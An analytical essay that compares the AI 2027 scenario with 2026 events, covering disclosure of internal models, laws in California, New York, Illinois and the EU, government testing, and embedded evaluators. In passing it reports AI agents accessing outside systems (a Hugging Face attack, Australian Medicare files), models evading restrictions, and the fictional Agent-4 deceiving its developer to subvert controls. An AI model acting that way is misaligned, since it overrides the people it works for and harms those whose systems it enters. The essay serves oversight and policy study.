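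The larger difference is the number of people and organisations that could reveal something. If OpenBrain's one whistleblower had stayed quiet, the public would still have known nothing about Agent-4. In 2026, outsiders learned about unreleased models from the labs themselves, a misconfigured website, a hacked company, invited investigators, and staff who talked to reporters. Stopping any one of these disclosures would have delayed only a small part of the news.

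These sources were not fully independent, though. Anthropic decided what went into the system card and the risk reports, and what METR could publish. If both labs had said nothing, outsiders would have had only the leaked drafts, Hugging Face's own account and unnamed employees. That would still have been more than the public gets before October in AI 2027, but it would have included almost no numbers.

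The Axios report was also less shocking than the scenario's leaked memo, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published examples of their models evading restrictions. It still prompted some politicians to ask for more information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK.

### What outsiders still could not see

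A lab can admit that a model exists and still reveal little about how it uses the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what labs should report and points out that no standard procedure for such reports exists. Of the items on that list, public information is scarcest on the quantities that drive the plot of AI 2027.

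Outsiders do not know how many copies of an internal model are running. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report the average monthly share of their internal computing that goes to such models. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case are one of the few indications of scale, but they come from a single evaluation, and a lab could run far more copies for ordinary research.

The public knows what kinds of work Anthropic used Model 2 for, but not how much of it the model did. Axios reported in August that the company used it for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. It matters a great deal whether the model writes routine software or designs its successor's training, and how long it works before a person checks the result. Charnock and colleagues ask for figures on both how long models work unsupervised and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

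Labs have described their safeguards for internal use in some detail, but outsiders can rarely tell how well these work. In one exception, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Gaps can also go unreported for a long time. The Next Web writes that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned this in August 2026, 15 months after the problem began.

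How much the models speed up research is the hardest of these to check from outside. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff for its February risk report, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. METR's November investigation was far more thorough, but Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up.

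### Could most withheld models still be unknown?

Outsiders heard about every model discussed so far. These cases show that a lab can withhold a model without keeping it secret, but not how often labs withhold models and keep them secret.

Outsiders surely don't know about most unreleased models. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release. This probably isn't very alarming, because a lab makes many versions during ordinary research, and most are likely to resemble Model 1, which was no great advance and was little used. The important question for the scenario is whether a lab is secretly relying on a model much better than any that outsiders know about.

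Leaks and incidents could help to estimate what share of important internal models the labs disclose, but there have been too few so far. If they exposed ten such models and the labs had already disclosed eight of them, that would suggest that labs disclose about 80%, provided that leaks are no more likely to expose the disclosed ones. The Mythos leak hardly counts, since it consisted of drafts of the disclosure itself. Outsiders also might not know whether a leaked codename belongs to a disclosed model, because "Model 2" and the other labels are not the names Anthropic uses internally, according to METR.

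A complete, dated list of the models used inside a lab, checked by an outsider, would be better evidence. METR's list partly meets this standard and makes a hidden Anthropic model far ahead of Model 4 less likely, but METR depended on what the company showed it. Records of computing power would be harder to evade. If an auditor could trace nearly all of a lab's chips to models on the list, few would be left for a large secret model. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so the possibility of an important secret model remains much more open at OpenAI, Google and the other labs.

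## Do disclosure laws cover models used only in-house?

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 from Britain's AI Security Institute by counting only external release as "deployment". Since AI 2027 came out, three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models have taken effect. The state laws define "deploy" much as OpenBrain does, but they also impose separate duties for internal use. A lab that withholds a model must therefore still tell state officials something about its risks, though very little of that information reaches the public.

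### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers a company once it starts a training run of that size, so OpenBrain could not avoid it by keeping Agent-2 in-house.

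The law's public reporting requirement depends on release. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law from an archive of AI legislation, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. Lending a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count.

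A third party does not have to be an ordinary customer. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, which looks more like use than evaluation. SB 53 therefore probably required Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it gave them access, though that report could have been far shorter than the system card Anthropic published. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely in-house, it would not have had to publish a report on it.

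A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. For internal use, the framework has to cover how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles models that might get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

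An earlier draft of the California bill had a clause on publishing internal-use assessments, according to the outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Later amendments replaced publication with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The lower maximum equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the run rate Reuters reported for July 2026.

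New York's law is very similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" the same way and requires the same quarterly summaries, but a company needs the regulator's agreement to report on a different schedule. Large developers must also register their owners, offices and contacts with the state, but they don't have to list their models.

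New York's regulator may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints, but doesn't mention the summaries. But New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in that state. A lab could sell one model in New York, and the law wouldn't cover a better one that it developed and used only in California.

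Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds independent audits. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the framework requirements, including those on internal use. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. The public gets a redacted copy of the audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, after everything OpenBrain does in secret in the scenario has happened.

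All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", including those involving models they have never released. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so OpenBrain would not have to report China's theft of Agent-2 on that ground.

Agent-4 fits the definition of an incident better. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenBrain's evidence that Agent-4 may be working against its makers could well qualify. New York and Illinois would then require a report within 72 hours, so state officials might hear of the problem before the *New York Times* did.

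### Europe and the meaning of "deploy"

In their April 2025 primer for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues argued that "deploy" in many legal texts can already cover internal use. On that reading, OpenBrain's excuse would often fail without any new law. The argument doesn't apply to the transparency reports required by the three later state laws, because each limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties, but it works better in Europe.

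The EU AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that this can cover a system used only by its developer. The Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. But one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model with tools and access to the company's code would usually meet this description.

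OpenBrain would have two good replies to the argument that the EU AI Act covers Agent-2. First, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for research. Second, the argument applies to systems put into service in the EU, and OpenBrain uses Agent-2 in America. Kwon and Casper think the Act's separate exemption for scientific research should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial models, but they acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

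Even if the Act did cover Agent-2, European officials would learn little about it. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when the developer places it on the market. Before that, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents.

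| Law | In force | Detailed report on a model | Regular reporting on internal use | Deadline for incidents | What the public sees about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Already | By external deployment, public | Confidential risk summary, usually every 3 months | 15 days | The company's framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | By external deployment, public | Confidential risk summary, usually every 3 months | 72 hours | The company's framework |
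| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | By external deployment, public | Confidential risk summary, usually every 3 months; annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | The framework and a redacted audit, both from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 for general-purpose models | On placing on the market, to regulators | High-level safety framework, to regulators | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No detailed report on the model |

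All three American laws shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What the states would learn about Agent-2

Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026 before Illinois acted, first point out that the boundary between research and deployment is unclear. A model that writes training code for its successor is doing work the company relies on, but it is also part of an experiment. California and New York regulate "extensive" internal use without specifying whether that depends on the number of copies, the hours they run or how much the company trusts the results.

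This ambiguity would not help OpenBrain much with Agent-2. Any sensible definition of extensive use would cover using a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. At most, OpenBrain could call Agent-2 an experiment for its first few weeks. The requirement for quarterly summaries doesn't depend on whether use is extensive.

Their next concern, that the laws treat models as fixed between assessments, is much more serious for a model like Agent-2, which changes daily. Suppose OpenBrain files one summary at the end of January 2027 and the next at the end of April. In between, it replaces Agent-2 with Agent-3 and makes about 11 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, based on the scenario's multipliers. Between the end of June and the end of September, it makes about seven years' worth. California's law lets each company decide how much a model must change before it needs a new public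 report, and small daily changes might never meet that threshold.

Kwon and Casper also point out that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. Released models attract customers, researchers and journalists, but officials learn about internal ones mostly from the company. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would not affect a model that never left the company.

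Still, the states would know more than they do in the scenario, where OpenBrain's silo includes nobody from a state government. Under the real laws, agencies in California, and probably New York and Illinois, would have had a confidential summary by the spring of 2027. But none of the three laws requires a summary to cover how capable the model is, how many copies are running or how much they speed up research. If OpenBrain had honestly concluded that the risk was low, its summary could be accurate but uninformative.

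One remedy is to base duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would then depend on the company to describe that use honestly. Kwon and Casper also consider applying the duties once the total computing power used to run a model passes a threshold. This would be easier to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model that uses little computing power or burden a harmless one that uses a lot.

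### What would a useful report contain?

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that could add detail to the states' vague summaries. Their proposal covers any model a lab uses for important internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. It would therefore apply to Agent-1 as well as Agent-2.

| Category | Examples of what a lab would report | Risks the proposal concedes |
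|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software work | Rivals learn about the lab's research strategy and may speed up their own |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work unsupervised | Rivals learn how the lab works; the answers may attract criticism |
| Safety measures | How the lab monitors its models; whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn where the safeguards are weak |
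| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; roughly how many staff have access | Labs may avoid examining their own practices too closely, or excuse them by pointing to worse rivals |

To address most of these risks, they propose publishing a short summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab's use of its models changes significantly. In AI 2027, the requirement to report significant changes sooner would matter far more than the 90-day schedule.

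Charnock and colleagues prioritise four items because the full list would be a burden. They would have labs explain which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, describe the safety measures in place, and report what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The fourth item is a broad account of where internal models differ in ability from public ones. The three state laws don't specifically require labs to report this capability gap.

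The proposal is less useful for measuring release lags. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but ranked that below questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. A lab could answer every question on their list without saying when its staff started using a model.

They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. The best precedent they give is a 2026 assessment by METR, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. The companies took part voluntarily, and a company in OpenBrain's position could decline.

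### Can release rules widen the gap?

A rule that applies only at public release can lengthen the time a model is used only in-house. Suppose a lab needs six more weeks to finish the assessments required for release, but may use the model internally in the meantime. If the model is Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress, the lab would make about four months of progress at the ordinary pace in those six weeks.

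*Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among measures that have delayed or could delay releases. The post is tentative about whether such rules do more harm than good. It recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

SB 53 probably delays releases only slightly. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release, and the kind of system card labs already wrote before the law is enough. The EU's requirements are heavier and more likely to delay a launch, at least in Europe. The clearest delays of 2026 came instead from Anthropic's own decision on Mythos Preview and the federal government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

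A lab might also keep a model in-house to avoid scrutiny. Kwon and Casper worry that the most capable systems will stay where oversight is weakest. Under current American laws, this would not be worthwhile for a leading lab, since a month's delay could easily cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and would save it only some paperwork. Labs would have more reason to keep models in-house if governments made the rules for release much stricter without changing the rules for internal use.

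Kwon and Casper suggest applying the same safety requirements to comparable internal models, which would remove this incentive. But labs need to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so a strict rule could delay the tests it is meant to encourage. In a footnote, *Beware delaying public deployment* says the best policy for models nearly or fully able to automate AI research would be to release them publicly before using them for that research.

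### Who may blow the whistle?

SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect the employee who leaks the Agent-4 memo to the press. They protect only disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

The rules also cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Perhaps 50 of the 200 employees in OpenBrain's silo would qualify because they work on security, risk policies or alignment. The 140 who work on capabilities probably would not, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a violation. An early version of SB 53 also covered contractors, but legislators removed that coverage.

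The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. A company may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter.

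Illinois has similar protections, while New York's law has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An OpenBrain employee who used California's lawful reporting route would inform officials rather than the public. The attorney general could pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the report would be exempt from public records requests, and the public would get only anonymised figures once a year. To be protected, the employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that OpenBrain had broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Believing that the public should know how good Agent-2 was would not be enough, because keeping a model secret does not in itself break any of the three state laws.

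## What did governments know, and when?

In AI 2027, a few dozen US officials know what OpenBrain's newest model can do, while Congress, most federal agencies and America's allies do not. OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027, a month after it starts using the model. Congress learns from the October leak how much it has missed, and subpoenas officials, executives and OpenBrain's alignment researchers.

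Officials may be able to run a model themselves, or they may only know its test results. In either case, they may not understand what the results imply. In the scenario, the White House hears about Agent-2 in February but doesn't grasp that an intelligence explosion is happening until August. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that when AI only doubled or tripled the speed of research, the speedup was easy to dismiss as the equivalent of hiring good assistants.

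### What American testers could see

The US government arranged early access to new models well before AI 2027 came out. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing by the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but its main work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both the American and British institutes, and gave o3 as an example of a model that outsiders had tested.

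On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had similar deals with three more companies. It said CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part through a joint task force, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

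This is better access than the scenario's officials seem to get from OpenBrain's presentation. NIST didn't name the unreleased models, though Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four weeks earlier, is an obvious candidate.

CAISI's position was weak in other ways. The agreements are voluntary, the centre has no permanent legal standing, and Meta was not among the five companies. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic.

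For AI 2027, the most important limit of CAISI's testing is its scope, which Tom's Hardware lists as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An evaluator could measure all three thoroughly and learn little about how much a model speeds up its developer's research. Officials in the scenario overlook the same thing because they are most interested in Agent-2's value in cyberwarfare.

It is harder to say when senior officials first heard about Mythos Preview. They may well have been briefed privately before the announcement, but their visible reaction came after it. By early May, Mythos had reportedly prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of new models before release. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* describes a month of concern about the model among governments, banks and utility companies.

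The Pentagon's role differs most from the scenario. In AI 2027, the Department of Defense is OpenBrain's most eager customer and has ten officials in the silo. In March 2026, the real department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. President Trump and the defense secretary then set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government. The department, one of the agencies best placed to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was therefore in a legal fight with the company.

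### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. According to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, this was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than hardware such as chips.

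Officials probably knew about the launch of Fable 5 in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch to find security flaws in the model. Officials reportedly raised no objection when the company told them it planned to release it.

Officials seem to have changed their minds when they learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly helped raise the alarm, and the discussions went as high as the Treasury secretary. Anthropic reportedly disputed how serious the problem was. The order and its dates are well established, but this account of the reasons relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, senior officials learned of the workaround from a company, after the government's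 own people had already examined the model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Four days earlier, it had restored some trusted American organisations' access to Mythos 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and "ensure alignment across the US Government". His wording suggests that agencies had disagreed about the model and that some examined it closely only after it was on sale.

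### GPT-5.6 and thirty days' notice

The evidence of early government knowledge is better for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI confirmed it. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and that it had presented its plans and the models' capabilities to officials before the launch. *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, doesn't specify how long before the launch OpenAI did this.

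The Decoder, also citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. According to the report, the request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick then phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

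Some senior officials knew about GPT-5.6 before the public did, and at least one cabinet member thought too few agencies had been consulted. Similarly, AI 2027 says that news of OpenBrain's models "percolates slowly" through the government.

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for giving the government such notice. Developers can offer the government certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. If Anthropic had followed this schedule with Mythos Preview, officials could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after staff began using it. But the 30 days count back from a planned release, and OpenBrain does not plan to release Agent-2 to anyone. Under a scheme like this, it might never have to decide whether to offer the model.

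It is hard to tell whether the scheme closes that hole, because the government has kept the details from the public. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The secrecy thus extended beyond the models, which the labs hide from the public in AI 2027, to the government's rules for examining them.

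### What reached Congress

Congress was slower than the executive in 2026, much as the scenario predicts. Its September briefings and probes came after the summer's incidents were public. Axios reported that month that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which had been public for almost two months.

None of this shows that lawmakers had access to an unreleased model or saw its test results before the public did. Members of the intelligence committees may have heard more in classified briefings. But Congressman Greg Casar asked to hear from the labs' employees directly in response to Mills's November report, and he would have had less reason to ask if Congress had already received a full account.

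Still, Congress had far more information than it does in the scenario. It could read the system card for Mythos Preview, whereas OpenBrain publishes nothing about Agent-2. Congress may soon learn more. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Democratic majorities elected in November will probably investigate the AI companies. The new Congress meets in January 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts to withhold Agent-2 that month, and the subpoenas come nine months later.

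Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs. An agency with good information of its own would have less need for such a probe.

### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The prediction about allies fails most clearly for Britain. In the scenario, the British government has no access to the models OpenBrain withholds until August 2027. In reality, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own network-attack test on Mythos Preview in April 2026, at most 65 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, and reported the results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. British officials therefore had access to models that ordinary customers could not use, along with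 test results for them.

Their access depends on the companies' goodwill. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. The June order shows that Washington could also interfere with access. It covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it would have stopped British testers from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 unless the government made an exception.

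Australia, which belongs to the Five Eyes alliance along with Britain, had a very different experience. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI itself knew what had happened, since it took the company about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

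Australia lacked information about an incident in its own systems, and early access to a model would not necessarily have provided it. A government with an excellent testing institute can still depend on the developer to report what an agent did last month. AI 2027 says little about this kind of ignorance and focuses on what governments don't know about the models OpenBrain keeps in-house.

Unlike Britain, which had a working relationship with the labs, the European Union had legal powers. It issued its first binding requests for information in August 2026. These requests are evidence that European regulators could demand answers, but not that they had run the models or understood the replies. The EU's authority over a model that a lab uses only in America would also be open to dispute.

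### Auditors inside the labs

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary, with no government regulation for now. As NPR describes them, the pledges provide for outside auditors but give officials no new access of their own.

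Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. A Justice Department task force followed on 5 November, aimed at foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. Mint's commentary *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says that Clayton's job includes planning for AI-enabled threats, and that Washington had neglected AI oversight "until very recently". CAISI had been testing models for much of that period, so its access evidently did not attract much high-level attention.

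The labs' own plans for outside scrutiny are more detailed. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, the two companies had taken quite different approaches.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask for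 removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

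OpenAI said the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, but they fall short of Altman's promise, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Transluce is not allowed to publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

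Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher, saying that these terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. The three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how the company dealt with outsiders, though being fired may have inclined them to judge it severely.

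Whatever the terms, the results will come late for anyone who wants to know about the models of 2026. If the work began when OpenAI signed the agreements, Transluce's six-week assessment would end in late December and Apollo's four months of work would end in March 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers are already using Agent-3 in the scenario.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, since its researchers work for a non-profit, are there by invitation, and lack the legal powers of a government inspector. Officials will generally learn what METR finds when everyone else does, unless METR or Anthropic tells them sooner.

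### How well does the prediction hold up?

| Case | Could officials run the model? | Did they know its test results? | Did they understand what the results implied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluations | Yes, including some unreleased models | Yes | Probably for cyber and weapons risks; unclear for AI research |
| Fable 5, before launch | Probably some could | At least in part | Not well enough to avoid a reversal within days |
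| GPT-5.6, before launch | Not stated | Yes, from OpenAI's presentation | Well enough to ask for a limited release |
| Congress, September 2026 | No sign of it | Only what was public | Unclear |
| UK institute, Mythos Preview and Astra | Yes | Yes | Probably for hacking |
| Australia, Medicare files | Not at issue | Not at issue | Officials lacked the basic facts for 84 days |
| EU information requests | No sign of it | The EU was asking | Unclear |

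The scenario seems right that the executive branch hears about new models long before Congress does, and that officials care most about hacking. The order on Fable 5, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the June executive order were all about security, and none was meant to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research.

Governments probably understood least about how fast AI development was moving inside the labs. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in comments quoted by ETV Bharat, that policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the pace because most of the research happens inside the labs. His comment is partly an admission, because Anthropic decides how much of its own research outsiders see.

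Better testing would be of limited help. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Officials with full access to Agent-2 could still have misjudged it, as OpenBrain's own staff misjudge the models that succeed it.

AI 2027 was wrong about Britain, at least for the models of 2026, and its picture of an executive branch that mostly listens to briefings also looks wrong. Real officials took one model away from its customers and chose who could use another, while the scenario's government does little in early 2027 beyond tightening security. One could object that the US government stepped in only when models were about to reach customers or already had. Officials have shown much less interest in what a lab does with a model it keeps to itself, which is the case AI 2027 describes.

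Public sources are not enough to test the figure of a few dozen officials. For Mythos Preview, it was certainly too low after 7 April, when anyone in government could read the system card, but nobody outside knows how many had heard of the model in the six weeks before. The number is also unknown for the models that matter most now. NIST's statement about unreleased models dates from May, before Anthropic had finished training Model 2, and it doesn't establish whether CAISI ever tested Model 2, GPT-6.1 Astra or the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof. Without revealing any scores, CAISI could settle this by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the date it received each one.

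## How far did public understanding lag?

In AI 2027, the public falls behind because hardly anyone can use OpenBrain's newest models and because the truth sounds like science fiction. Judging by American surveys from 2025 and 2026, it has probably mattered more so far that people didn't use the strong models they had access to. When Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, about half of American adults did not use AI chatbots at all, though they could have learned a good deal about AI from the models already available.

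In AI 2027's account of mid-2025, the best AI agents cost hundreds of dollars a month, and social media is full of stories about tasks that agents bungle. Someone who had only read those stories would underrate the best agents, even though anyone with enough money could try one.

### Which models did people use?

The figure of one half comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. Of those surveyed, 96% had heard at least a little about AI, but 51% did not use chatbots, and only 18% were very or extremely confident in their ability to use one.

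Anthropic's models reached few people directly. Epoch AI (2026) and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults in March and April whether they had used Claude in the past week. In three rounds, 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% said yes. If Anthropic had added Mythos Preview to Claude that April, it would have been available to the roughly one adult in 23 who used Claude in a given week. More people might have signed up to try it, and withholding a model from ChatGPT's much larger audience would matter more.

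Surveys usually ask which service people use, not which model, so they can't show how many had tried the strongest model on sale. OpenAI's best models before GPT-5 were its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had been using one on a given day before GPT-5 launched. Within days of the launch, those shares rose to 24% and 7%. ChatGPT had begun switching to reasoning automatically for harder questions, and this new default probably increased use more than months of availability had.

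No published survey appears to have asked people about Mythos Preview by name, and the nearest substitute is a question about its maker, Anthropic. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. The survey ran from 13 to 20 March, just before the model's existence leaked. Anthropic was known to 47% of them, compared with 74% for OpenAI and 96% for Google. Only 1.8% claimed to know an invented company on the list, so few people were ticking names at random. More than half of voters would therefore not have recognised the company behind Mythos Preview when they heard the news.

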